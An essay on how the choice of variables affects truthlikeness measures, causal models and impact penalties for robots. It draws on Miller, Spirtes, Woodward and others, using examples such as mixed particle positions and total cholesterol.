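Tichý denied that Miller's languages are translations of each other. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in one variable in the ordinary language, but their supposed translations differ in three. Tichý inferred that the two languages describe different sets of possibilities, and Graham Oddie defended a similar view. On this account, a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are closest to it.

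Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated* develops this into a dilemma. If "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are basic concepts, independent of rain and wind, there is no rule for translating between the languages, and the two counts do not conflict because they concern different things. If the words are instead shorthand for combinations of hot, rainy and windy, the translation works, but we should write out the shorthand before counting. "Cold, rainy and windy" will then contain one mistake however we first phrased it.

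We can write out the shorthand only if we know which words are shorthand. Raclavský mentions a system in which "rainy" is derived and "Minnesotan" is basic, but mostly sets it aside. Denying the translation also creates a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, physicists can build classical mechanics on mass and position or on mass and momentum. If different basic concepts always meant different possibilities, the two versions would be hard to compare. The denial doesn't help the robot's designer either. The same objects end up on the floor whether or not two descriptions of them express the same proposition, so the designer still has to decide which description the penalty should use.

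Other philosophers accept that closeness to the truth depends on the choice of concepts. In 1978 Ilkka Niiniluoto wrote that "degrees of truthlikeness should be relativized to conceptual systems". Raclavský agrees, and compares Miller's demand to insisting that a length have the same number in metres and in yards. The comparison leaves out the troubling part of Miller's example, which is that translation reverses which of two theories is closer to the truth. Converting metres to yards multiplies every length by the same factor, so the longer of two planks stays longer.

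Still, people often know which concepts suit their purposes. The owner of the shelf wants an unbroken mirror and doesn't care whether it matches the vase. A designer who relies on this knowledge has chosen the variables by asking what people want.

### Miller's own distance

Miller also proposed a distance that does not depend on the language. *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance* (Miller 1977) treats a theory as the set of states it allows, and defines the distance between two theories as the set of states that exactly one of them allows. Redefining words does not change these sets.

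The drawback is that if one false theory implies another, the stronger one always counts as closer to the truth. So if a theory falsely claims that there are nine planets, adding that they are all made of green cheese would improve it. Miller admitted that there were plenty of reasons to be unhappy with this result.

The measure has a further drawback for comparing single states, as an impact penalty does. A complete description allows just one state, so the distance between two different complete descriptions always consists of exactly two states. By size, every pair is therefore equally far apart, as the permutation argument requires. Miller noticed a related oddity, which is that his conditions rule out two pairs of worlds that are close together within each pair but far apart between pairs, even though it seems that such pairs should exist.

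We can get unequal distances by weighting each state by its probability. The distance between two different states is then the sum of their probabilities, regardless of what they have in common. An impact penalty based on this distance would penalize a rare disaster less than a common mishap.

### Concepts that nature singles out

A realist can say that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" mark genuine divisions in nature, unlike "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". Armstrong left it to science to find the genuine properties, and the best guess would be the basic properties of fundamental physics. But as Blumson notes, ordinary objects usually resemble each other in respects other than charge and spin. A vase and its fragments contain much the same particles with the same charges.

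Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a genuine property occupies a convex region in a space of possibilities, meaning that anything between two of its members is also a member. "Minnesotan" fails this test if the dimensions of the space are hot, rainy and windy. Hot, rainy and windy weather is Minnesotan, and so is cold, dry and windy weather, but hot, dry and windy weather lies between them and is not. If the dimensions are instead hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, "rainy" fails in the same way. The test therefore requires a reason to start with one space rather than another. Gärdenfors starts with a space of qualities supported by evidence from psychology and language.

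If we are unsure which properties are genuine, we can give each candidate list a probability and average the distances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests for truthlikeness. For the shelf, suppose we give the ordinary variables a probability of 80% and the matching variables 20%. The straight path then averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 changes, and the detour averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The detour has the lower average whenever the ordinary variables have a probability above one half.

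Titelbaum (2010) argues in *Not Enough There There* that evidence alone cannot supply these probabilities. Suppose a rule for weighing evidence treats all properties alike, so that two hypotheses get equal support whenever swapping properties turns each into the other and leaves the evidence the same. Titelbaum proved that such a rule can never favour one hypothesis over another unless they are already logically related to the evidence, for instance because it rules one of them out. Some properties therefore need special treatment before any evidence comes in. Observations do not entail which properties deserve it, so learning this from observation already requires a rule that favours some of them.

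An investigator who starts with a preference can still look for signs that it is a good one. One sign the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions is whether a property takes part in genuine causal relations. Rain wets the ground on both hot and cold days, whereas Minnesotan weather wets it only on hot days.

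## Spirtes's particles and total cholesterol: mixed variables in causal models

Researchers who infer causes from data also have to choose their variables, and some have asked whether causal relations can show which choice is right. They often write a causal model as a set of structural equations, each giving one variable's value as a function of variables at earlier times. Such an equation holds however the earlier values came about, including when someone intervenes to set them.

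In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007), Peter Spirtes showed that when two sets of variables describe the same causal system, an action that changes one variable in one set can change two in the other.

### Two particles

Spirtes imagined two particles on a line, at positions P1 and P2. They do not affect each other, and each stays where it is unless somebody moves it. Spirtes then described the same particles with two mixed variables:

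C = 2P1 + P2

D = P1 + 2P2

This is a recoding, because we can work out the positions from C and D:

P1 = (2C − D)/3

P2 = (2D − C)/3

The mixed variables obey equally simple equations. If nobody touches the particles, C and D keep their values too.

Suppose P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes one position but both mixed variables. The reverse happens if we start with C at 1 and D at 3 and set C to 0 while leaving D alone. That changes one mixed variable but moves both particles. (Spirtes's preprint gives the starting positions for this step as −5/3 and 13/3, but its own formulas give −1/3 and 5/3.)

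| Action | P1 | P2 | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set P1 to 0, leave P2 alone | 2 → 0 | stays at 3 | 7 → 3 | 8 → 6 |
| Set C to 0, leave D alone | −1/3 → −1 | 5/3 → 2 | 1 → 0 | stays at 3 |

As with Miller's weather, the number of changed variables depends on the language. In Spirtes's example, what counts as an intervention on a single variable also depends on the language. An intervention sets one variable and changes others only through that variable's effects. Moving the first particle is an intervention on P1, but not on C or D, because it sets both at once. The values it sets depend on the position of the second particle. If the second particle is at 3, moving the first to 0 sets C to 3 and D to 6, but if the second is at 10, the same move sets C to 10 and D to 20.

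C and D do have one suspicious feature, which is that they violate causal modellers' usual assumption that variables with no causal connection are independent. Spirtes assumed that the two positions are statistically independent, each with a variance of 1, which gives C and D a correlation of 0.8. Yet neither causes the other, and they have no hidden common cause, since the positions are the same facts as C and D described differently, not earlier events.

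This suggests choosing variables that are independent of each other. But if the positions follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance, their sum and difference are independent too, so the test gives no reason to prefer the positions. Spirtes notes that infinitely many descriptions pass the test in such systems. The test is more useful with other distributions. For example, the sum and difference of two dice are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the sum is 12, the difference must be 0.

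The test can also favour a gerrymandered variable. Suppose a vase and a mirror stand on the same shelf, and whether the vase is intact or broken, the mirror is in the same state nine times in ten. Then "the vase is intact" and "the mirror is intact" are correlated, but "the vase is intact" and "the mirror matches the vase" are independent.

### A large move that counts as a small one

A penalty can measure how much each variable changes instead of counting the variables that change, but then its size depends on their units. Let U = P1 + P2 and V = 0.001(P1 − P2). These variables also determine both positions. If a robot moves the first particle 500 units to the right and the second 500 units to the left, U changes by 0 and V by 1. If it nudges the first particle one unit to the right, U changes by 1 and V by 0.001. A penalty that adds up the changes is 1 for the large move and 1.001 for the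 nudge. If the variables were the positions P1 and P2, the penalties would be 1,000 and 1.

Statistics offers a remedy for mixtures like these. The Mahalanobis distance compares each change with how much the variables usually vary, and allows for the correlations between them. For Spirtes's particles, the squared distance is

(ΔP1)² + (ΔP2)² = (5(ΔC)² − 8ΔC·ΔD + 5(ΔD)²)/9

where Δ stands for the change in a variable. When the first particle moves from 2 to 0, the left side is 4. C falls by 4 and D by 2, so the right side is (80 − 64 + 20)/9, which is also 4. The distance is the same for U and V, and for any other pair of weighted sums that determines the positions.

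With the three yes-or-no weather variables, the only distance that didn't depend on the choice of language made all changes the same size. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this result because it only has to stay the same when we replace variables with weighted sums of them, and because it uses information about how much things usually vary. It can still give different answers if we replace a position with its cube. It also measures how unusual a change is, which may have little to do with how much the change matters. Nudging a painting that nobody has touched for years could count as a larger change than draining half of a reservoir whose level rises and falls by that much every year.

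### A one-way cause that becomes a cycle

In another of Spirtes's examples, one variable affects the other. Let A depend only on a background factor a, and let B depend on A and on a second background factor b:

A = a

B = 3A + b

The influence runs one way. If somebody changes A, B changes too, but changing B leaves A as it was.

Now let C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. Spirtes translates the equations by rewriting each mixed variable in terms of A and B, applying the equations above, and then translating A back into C and D. Once the system has settled, the result is

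C = D − (2a + b)

D = (4C + a + 2b)/3

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, then A is 1, B is 3, C is 5 and D is 7. These values satisfy both equations. The one-way link from A to B has become a cycle in which C and D depend on each other, and the two background terms are correlated because both contain a and b.

Spirtes was mainly concerned with the difficulties researchers face when they start with the wrong variables. Methods existed for inferring causal systems with cycles and for inferring systems with correlated background factors, but they were slower and less informative than methods for simple systems. When Spirtes wrote, no known method was provably reliable for systems with both.

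An impact penalty that counted every variable downstream of an action would also depend on the description used. An agent that changes only B affects one variable in the original description and two in the translated one. In a larger system, mixing can connect many otherwise separate variables, which brings back Arbital's problem that every action seems to affect everything.

### Separate places

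Spirtes considers an obvious reason to prefer the positions to C and D. Each position belongs to its own region of space, whereas C and D each depend on both regions. To change C without changing D, someone would have to move both particles at the same instant, moving the second particle half as far as the first and in the opposite direction. How far the particles must move to set C to a chosen value also depends on where both of them are. Since no signal can pass between them faster than light, there is no reliable way to do this unless some strange quantum effect links them.

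Even so, Spirtes denies that this argument settles which variables to use in general. A prediction about what happens when C changes alone doesn't require a reliable way to change C alone, because the prediction is still correct if the change happens by accident. Actions such as passing a law or prescribing a drug are also complicated, and usually nobody knows in advance which variable they will change on its own. The natural actions may turn out to be interventions on the mixed variables.

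Spirtes adds that many variables do not have separate locations. IQ and personality are both properties of one person, and output and inflation are both properties of one economy. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, similarly distinguish the voltage at one component of a circuit, which can change only after a signal reaches that component, from gross national product, which has no particular location.

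Allowing only local variables would let a designer exclude some of the robot's bad variables, such as "the mirror matches the vase", which concerns two places. But it would not exclude Miller's "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", which describe the air in one place just as "hot", "rainy" and "windy" do. The merged variable "the floor is clean" is also local, so it would be allowed too.

The rule would also exclude some very important variables. The distance between two trains on the same track is a mixed variable of the form P1 − P2, and it matters more than the position of either train. The speed of light also does little to limit a robot with two arms, since light crosses a room in a few billionths of a second.

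### Interventions as a tie-breaker

Frederick Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes's result to linear models in general, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a background term. We can write such a model as

x = Bx + e

where x is the list of variables, B contains the strengths of their effects on each other, and e contains the background terms. If T is any reversible way of mixing the variables and y = Tx, then

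y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te

The new equation has the same form as the old one. Eberhardt notes that the two matrices of effects have the same eigenvalues, which determine whether a linear system reaches an equilibrium, so if one description reaches an equilibrium, the other does too. Eberhardt concludes that the difficulty of telling such descriptions apart is "quite general", though the example with two particles may look forced.

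Eberhardt then asked whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could help us choose. An experimenter who moves one particle and leaves the other alone has shown that the positions are the real variables only if we already know that the action was an intervention on a single variable. Someone who uses C and D can describe the same action as setting two variables at once, and both descriptions predict the result correctly.

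Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with an invented conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unaffected. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. When he finally finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, she says her theory has passed. But she would have rejected any other result, so the theory could not have failed.

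Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. They list four reasonable requirements for deciding which actions count as which interventions:

- If an action produces the same data as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions that would produce different data.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are in the model.
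- An action that creates new statistical dependencies between variables, beyond those the model allows, is not an intervention.

Together, these requirements imply that an action which changes the data counts as an intervention exactly when the model's prediction for that intervention comes true. Every model that fits the passive observations then passes every experiment. To make a model testable, we have to give up at least one requirement, for example by insisting that every action sets only one variable.

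With that kind of assumption, interventions can identify variables. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a researcher can recover hidden variables from mixed data if the interventions are perfect, meaning that they cut a variable off from its usual causes. The method recovers the variables except for their order and scale, so it would separate P1 from C but would not determine whether a designer should multiply a variable by 0.001. Jørgensen and colleagues add that relying on such a model for predictions requires assumptions about every possible action, including untried ones.

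Janzing and Garrido Mejia instead start by declaring some actions elementary. In their example, a player has an urn of red and blue balls and may swap a red ball for a blue one or vice versa, or add or remove a red ball. The player can change the number of red balls alone in one move, but changing the number of blue balls alone takes at least two. By their definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls. They acknowledge that this may seem surprising if we think of the red balls as the raw material for the blue ones, and that a different set of elementary actions could give a different answer.

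For a robot, the elementary actions could be the movements its body can make. If it has one gripper, it moves one particle at a time, and P1 and P2 are the natural variables. If it operates a lever that moves one particle two units forward and the other one unit back, C is a natural variable, because the lever leaves D unchanged. But a measure of impact based on elementary actions would depend on the equipment available, and a single elementary action can have a large effect, as when pressing a switch cuts off a hospital's power.

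### The simpler causal system

In Spirtes's second example, a preference for simpler causal systems favors A and B, as expected. A and B need one causal link and have independent background factors, whereas their mixtures need a cycle and have correlated background factors. The preference doesn't settle the choice between two normally distributed positions and their sum and difference, because the variables within each pair are independent and have no causal links.

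In other cases the simpler system is the mixed one. Suppose two neighbouring rooms lose heat to each other and to the outside. Let R1 and R2 be their temperatures in degrees above the temperature outdoors, and suppose that each hour

R1 becomes 0.6R1 + 0.3R2

R2 becomes 0.3R1 + 0.6R2

Each room's temperature affects the other's, but the sum R1 + R2 and the difference R1 − R2 don't affect each other. Each hour, the sum shrinks to 0.9 of its value and the difference to 0.3. The sum and difference therefore give a simpler description, while the separate temperatures give a more local one. A person sleeping in one of the rooms cares about that room's temperature, even though it belongs to the more complicated description.

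The simplest system, like the variable with the shortest description, is useless for measuring impact. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a model whose only variable is always 0 counts as a valid causal model by their definition, because its predictions never fail.

They also consider counting only the simplest ways of bringing something about. If we want to know how smoking affects the heart, we should not study people who start smoking and take up hard exercise to compensate, because that is a needlessly complicated way to start smoking. This helps in deciding what counts as an intervention, but the answer depends on how we measure simplicity. In their example, a player chooses among six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the three on the left win, so a model predicts that going left wins two times in three. The prediction is correct if the simplest way to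 go left is to pick one of the three at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the prediction is wrong, because the player always goes to the nearest position on the left, which loses.

### Total cholesterol

Unlike C and D, total cholesterol loses information. Blood carries cholesterol mainly as LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which researchers have associated with a lower risk. Early tests measured only their sum.

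Suppose a patient's LDL rises from 100 to 120 and HDL falls from 60 to 40. By this account both changes are bad for the heart, but total cholesterol stays at 160. An agent that plans the patient's diet and has an impact penalty based on total cholesterol would receive no penalty for this change. It would receive a penalty for raising HDL by 20 and leaving LDL alone, which would be good for the patient.

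Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, worked through a simplified version with invented figures:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to "medium" leads to a 10% or 80% risk of heart disease, depending on how it is set. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would measure the effect of the particular drug or diet that the experimenters used. Passive observation would also be misleading. In Spirtes and Scheines's imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, which is the wrong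 risk for both ways of setting the total to medium.

A recoding can become ambiguous in the same way if we drop some of its variables. Spirtes shows this with a variable that records whether two others are equal, and his argument applies to the shelf. If the ontology contains "the mirror matches the vase" and "the vase is intact", then changing only the match means breaking the mirror. If it contains the match and "the mirror is intact", changing only the match means breaking the vase. If it contains only the match, we have no reason to choose either meaning.

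Averages can make the direction of causation unclear. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a case in which X1 affects Y1 and Y2 affects X2. Let X be the average of X1 and X2, and Y the average of Y1 and Y2. Someone who raises X by changing X1 will find that Y rises too, and conclude that X causes Y. Someone who raises Y by changing Y2 will conclude that Y causes X.

Merging LDL and HDL into total cholesterol is sometimes harmless. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a case in which the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total. Every way of bringing the total to medium then has the same effect on the risk of heart disease. But in their model, high HDL also raises the risk of a second disease from 20% to 90%, and high LDL raises the risk of a third from 30% to 80%. If a patient goes from high HDL and low LDL to the reverse, the total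 and the risk of heart disease stay the same, while the risk of the second disease falls by 70 percentage points and that of the third rises by 50.

Whether total cholesterol is a good variable therefore depends on which effects we want to track. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong similarly argues that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect of interest. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) treats the cholesterol example as a violation of a condition on merging, because the two ways of having a medium total have different effects on heart disease.

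A rule that allows merging states only when they have the same effects would help with the vase, but only if the ontology includes the right effects. Neither an intact vase nor a swept-up one leaves shards that could cut someone's foot, but only the intact one can hold flowers. If the ontology includes cut feet but not having somewhere to put flowers, the rule permits merging the two states into "intact or swept up". So the designer still has to choose which effects to include, and a bad choice can hide a bad variable.

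Data can sometimes reveal that a variable is a merger. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider a researcher who observes total cholesterol and the two other diseases, but not LDL or HDL. The diseases are independent in the whole population but related among people with the same total, because someone with less HDL must have more LDL. A standard search method would wrongly conclude that both diseases cause total cholesterol. Casini and colleagues instead look for the independent random influences behind each variable. Total cholesterol has none of its own, since everything that shifts it also affects one of the diseases, which shows that it is a merger. The statistical technique they suggest for finding these influences fails if the data are normally distributed. The method also requires observing enough effects of LDL and HDL, so an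 agent that tracked only the total could not use it.

*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) avoids the loss by treating cholesterol as a single variable with two components, LDL and HDL. Researchers may still add the two components to make it easier to test whether cholesterol affects heart disease, as long as they apply the conclusion to the pair and not to the total.

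An impact penalty that measures LDL and HDL separately would register the change in the patient's blood as 40, since LDL rises by 20 and HDL falls by 20. But keeping all the information does not guarantee a sensible distance. If the penalty instead uses total cholesterol and one thousandth of the difference between LDL and HDL, the same change counts as 0.04. Lowering LDL by a single unit counts as 1.001, about 25 times as much.

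## Woodward's criteria for good variables, applied to the bad ones

In Spirtes's examples, researchers can describe one system accurately in several ways. James Woodward, in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), starts from the assumption that some of these descriptions are still better than others for finding and explaining causes. Woodward is a philosopher of science who holds that X causes Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. He proposes seven criteria for good variables:

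- There should be a clear answer to what would happen if somebody manipulated the variable. Nobody can double the moon's distance from the earth, but Newton's laws say what would happen to the tides.
- Manipulating the variable should have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest. LDL meets this criterion for heart disease, and total cholesterol doesn't.
- It should be possible, at least in principle, to set the variable whatever values the others have. "The sofa is red" and "the sofa is scarlet" fail together, because a scarlet sofa is always red.
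- The variables should satisfy the causal Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else except its own effects gives us further information about it. If we know that it rained last night, finding one lawn wet tells us nothing more about the lawn next door.
- Causes should determine their effects as nearly as possible. "The water has reached 100 degrees" is better in this respect than "the stove is on" as a cause of boiling.
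- The relationships should be stable when background conditions change. Pressing a doorbell gets the attention of the people inside at any hour, whereas shouting through the door works only when the street is quiet.
- The resulting diagram of causes should show the real dependencies. A model that includes barometers and storms but leaves out air pressure might suggest that barometers cause storms.

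Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, discusses a further criterion from Woodward's earlier papers, proportionality, which requires a cause to be just specific enough for its effect. Suppose a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "The target was red" fits the pecking better than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too.

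Woodward justifies the criteria by their usefulness for a goal, but he doesn't think this makes them subjective. He means a broad goal, such as explaining causes or making predictions. A psychologist's personal preference for variables that describe behaviour would not count. Once we have chosen the goal, the system we are studying determines which variables serve it. A barometer reading is useful for predicting storms but not for explaining them, whatever anyone prefers. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) similarly argues that nature provides no uniquely correct set of variables, but that we can criticize a choice by showing that it leads to inaccurate, misleading or incomplete predictions.

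### Five bad variables

Woodward was not writing about impact penalties, but we can apply his list to five of the bad variables from the earlier examples.

| Variable | Criterion it fails | Reason | When it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grue-like vase (G): intact before noon, or broken from noon on | Stability | Knocking the vase over changes G from 1 to 0 in the morning and from 0 to 1 in the afternoon | The variables for its causes and effects switch at noon too |
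| Disjunctive vase: intact, or broken by the agent | Unambiguous effects | An intact vase can hold flowers and a smashed one can't, but both can have the value 1 | No other variable in the model depends on whether the vase is whole |
| Minnesotan: hot and rainy, or neither | Stability | Changing the rain to make the weather Minnesotan wets the ground on a hot day and keeps it dry on a cold one | The effect depends on whether heat and rain go together |
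| Particle mixture: C = 2P1 + P2 | Causal Markov condition | C and P1 + 2P2 have a correlation of 0.8, but neither causes the other and they have no common cause | The two mixtures are independent |
| Total cholesterol | Unambiguous effects | A medium total can mean a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease | All the effects of interest depend only on the total |

All five variables fail Woodward's criteria when the rest of the model is ordinary, but each can pass in other circumstances, because most of the criteria concern how variables relate to each other.

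"Minnesotan" can even be the better variable. Suppose a plant needs rain in hot weather but rots if it gets rain in cold weather. It thrives in Minnesotan weather and suffers otherwise, so "Minnesotan" has a stable effect on the plant, while the effect of "rainy" reverses with the temperature. The causal Markov condition doesn't reliably exclude "Minnesotan" either. If it rains half the time in both hot and cold weather, "hot" and "Minnesotan" are independent. If it instead rains 80% of the time in both, hot weather is Minnesotan 80% of the time and cold weather only 20%, so the two variables are correlated although neither causes the other.

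The verdict on C also depends on the variances and correlation of the two positions. If the positions had equal variances and a correlation of −0.8, C and P1 + 2P2 would be uncorrelated, and the positions would be the pair that violated the condition.

The grue-like vase passes if we redefine its causes in the same way. Let K be 1 if something has knocked the vase over and 0 otherwise, and suppose the vase breaks exactly when this happens, so that v = 1 − K. Now let K′ equal K before noon and 1 − K from noon on. Before noon, G = v = 1 − K = 1 − K′. From noon on, G = 1 − v = K = 1 − K′. So at every hour

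G = 1 − K′

and this relationship is as stable and deterministic as the one between v and K. Woodward's criteria exclude G from a model that contains K, but they give no reason to prefer v and K to G and K′.

The manipulation criteria depend on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something else did. *Counterfactuals and Grue* points out that people who agree on how to define "green" and "grue" can still disagree about counterfactuals, since these are claims about the world. This could break the symmetry Goodman found between the two vocabularies, but someone who uses G and K′ need not disagree with us about any counterfactual. Like us, they expect shards on the carpet if something knocks the vase over at one o'clock. They describe this as K′ falling to 0 and G rising to 1.

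A designer can rule out G by choosing some variables in advance, such as the signals to the robot's wheels, because the same signal has opposite effects on G in the morning and the afternoon. This requires the designer to already have a few variables they trust.

Even the ordinary variable "intact or broken" doesn't fully meet the criteria. Breaking a vase on a carpet where people walk barefoot may lead to a cut foot, while breaking it in a dustbin probably won't, so the effect of setting the variable to "broken" is ambiguous. In practice we can use the criteria only to judge some variables better than others.

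### A disjunction that passes every test

Franklin-Hall objects that Woodward's approach has no effective constraints on variables. She asks why an explanation from biology or economics is sometimes better than a more detailed physical one. Woodward had suggested that proportionality could explain this. But his account allows anything with at least two possible values to be a variable, and Franklin-Hall uses this to build variables that satisfy his criteria but explain very little.

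She begins the pigeon example with a variable that has only two values, "scarlet target" and "cyan target". The pigeon pecks at the scarlet target and not at the cyan one, so each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect. "Red" and "not red" match the pecking in the same way, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

The natural repair, requiring a variable to cover all the possibilities, excludes the first variable because a green target is neither scarlet nor cyan, but it also favours long disjunctions. The pigeon might also peck because someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum electrically, so the variable that covers the possibilities best is "red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", with "none of these" as its other value. Similarly, if foxes have reduced the number of rabbits in a field, the requirement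 would replace "there were more foxes" as the preferred cause with a disjunction that also included floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

Stability seems to favor "red" over the disjunction, because the disjunction depends on the background conditions that each of its items requires. The red target requires light, and the food may require enough moving air to carry its smell. Franklin-Hall responds by writing these conditions into the variable. Its first value becomes "a red target in sufficient light with the necessary nerves intact, or food with enough moving air, or ...", and so on through every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. This variable is proportional, covers every possibility and depends on no further background conditions. She concludes that the criteria favor a variable that no scientist would use.

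Franklin-Hall was criticizing Woodward's earlier papers, and one criterion on his later list, that variables should have unambiguous effects, partly addresses her criticism. If the pigeon's weight is also a variable of interest, her disjunction has ambiguous effects, because food makes the pigeon heavier and tickling doesn't. The more effects a model includes, the fewer such disjunctions meet the criterion. But hers meets it if pecking is the only effect of interest. Woodward (2021) discussed her criticism and maintained that his framework can help find the right level of explanation, which may be high or low depending on the facts.

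Franklin-Hall considers two further constraints. We could require variables to describe natural properties, as Lewis did, but she suspects that philosophers would copy their list of these properties from the sciences. Or we could follow the philosopher John Campbell and prefer variables that people can already manipulate. We can change someone's behavior much more easily by talking to them than by rearranging their neurons, which may be a reason to explain that behavior psychologically.

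### When an intervention is well-defined

Dong examines what it takes for an intervention to be well-defined, and gives two conditions for an intervention on X used to study its effect on Y:

- The effect of X on Y must be sufficiently determinate under ideal interventions. An ideal intervention cuts X off from its usual causes, affects Y only through X, and has no connection with Y's other causes. It only has to be conceivable, so moving the moon qualifies.
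- Researchers must be able to work out that effect reasonably unambiguously from the intervention they actually have, with the resources available to them.

A trial of total cholesterol and heart disease can fail the first condition however well the researchers run it, because different mixtures of LDL and HDL can give the same total. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how the research would then seem contradictory. Some trials would find that high cholesterol increases heart disease and others would find the opposite, but the results would agree once the reader looked at LDL and HDL separately.

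Some researchers want to avoid such ambiguity by counting only treatments, such as drugs and diets, as causes. Dong thinks this is too strict. Since a variable may suit one study but not another, he would replace the question "Is X a cause?" with "Should we use X as a cause in this type of study?"

*Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends the opposite view, that the effect of setting a variable doesn't depend on how it is set. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman had argued that obesity has no single effect on mortality, because losing weight by dieting and losing it by exercise have different consequences. The paper replies that the effect of obesity is by definition the effect of a hypothetical minimal intervention, one that changes obesity and only what must change with it.

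The idea of a minimal intervention is hard to apply to total cholesterol. Suppose we want to raise a patient's total by 20. We could raise LDL by 20, raise HDL by 20, or raise each by 10. If we measure the size of a change by adding up the changes in LDL and HDL, all three are equally small. If we add up the squares of those changes, raising each by 10 is the smallest. We therefore need a measure of distance to identify the minimal intervention, so we can't use minimal interventions to choose the measure of distance for an impact penalty. The patient's health also depends on the diet the agent actually chose, even if a smaller intervention would have reached the same total.

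Dong's account gives a useful test if the designer can name the effect of interest. For an agent that manages heart patients, the effect is heart disease, and the test excludes total cholesterol. A general impact penalty has no single effect of interest, because it was supposed to cover accidents that nobody had listed in advance.

### Deciding what counts as a manipulation

Woodward's first three criteria assume that we know which actions manipulate which variables. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a natural way of deciding this is circular, as in the conversation where Sofia accepts Omar's action as an intervention on B only if it leaves A alone.

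In their example, A has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and the two are correlated. Sofia thinks that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A's mean and variance will stay the same.

Someone who thinks that B causes A would instead expect A to have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5 and, like Sofia, could reject any action that gave a different result. No experiment could then refute either theory.

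Jørgensen and colleagues also show that, under mild technical conditions on the data, a causal model can reproduce the results of any set of actions, whichever variables we choose. We connect every pair of variables with an arrow, without creating a cycle, and describe each action as an intervention on as many variables as necessary. This works for C and P1 + 2P2 as well as for the positions of the particles.

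A criterion based on manipulation alone therefore can't exclude a variable. We also need to decide which actions count as which interventions before we see the results. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five ways of doing so that make it possible to refute a causal model.

Suppose a designer declares in advance that the command "push the first particle one unit to the right" is an intervention on C alone. The model then predicts that P1 + 2P2 will stay the same. This is wrong because the push raises C by 2 and P1 + 2P2 by 1. The error refutes the model but not the choice of variables, because the designer can keep C and declare that the command sets both mixtures. To reject C itself, we also need a rule such as "each command should set only one variable", and whether C breaks that rule depends on which commands the robot has.

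### Looking for merged variables in data

The statistical test that Casini and colleagues devised for merged variables, which they call ill-defined, doesn't require any manipulation. If researchers observe total cholesterol and one disease caused by each kind of cholesterol, the test classifies total cholesterol as ill-defined when:

- the two diseases are independent of each other;
- each disease is related to total cholesterol;
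- the diseases are related to each other among people with the same total;
- no random influence affects total cholesterol without also affecting one of the diseases.

The last condition is needed because the other three also hold when two things really affect total cholesterol. Suppose the researchers observe how much dairy and olive oil people eat, where dairy affects LDL and olive oil affects HDL. The amounts eaten are independent of each other, both are related to total cholesterol, and they are related to each other among people with the same total. Using a standard search method, the researchers would conclude that both foods affect total cholesterol, and this time they would be right. The difference is that LDL and HDL also vary for reasons unconnected with these foods, so total cholesterol has random influences that neither food shares.

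The proof assumes that the random influences are independent of each other, that each simply adds to the effects of the other causes, and that there are no causal cycles. It also assumes that the well-defined variables satisfy the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, a condition that rules out causal influences that exactly cancel. Casini and colleagues suggest using independent component analysis to find the influences in real data, but this technique fails if the data are normally distributed.

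Whether a variable is well-defined also depends on what the researchers observe. Total cholesterol is well-defined in a study of dairy food and total cholesterol alone, but ill-defined in a study that includes a disease caused by HDL.

We can apply the test to Spirtes's particles if each has a sensor that reports its position with some random error. If the positions are independent and not normally distributed, C meets all four conditions, so the test classifies it as ill-defined. If someone instead starts from C and P1 + 2P2 and gives each mixture its own sensor, the readings are correlated, so the test doesn't classify P1 as ill-defined. This is an advantage over counting changed variables, which treats the two descriptions alike.

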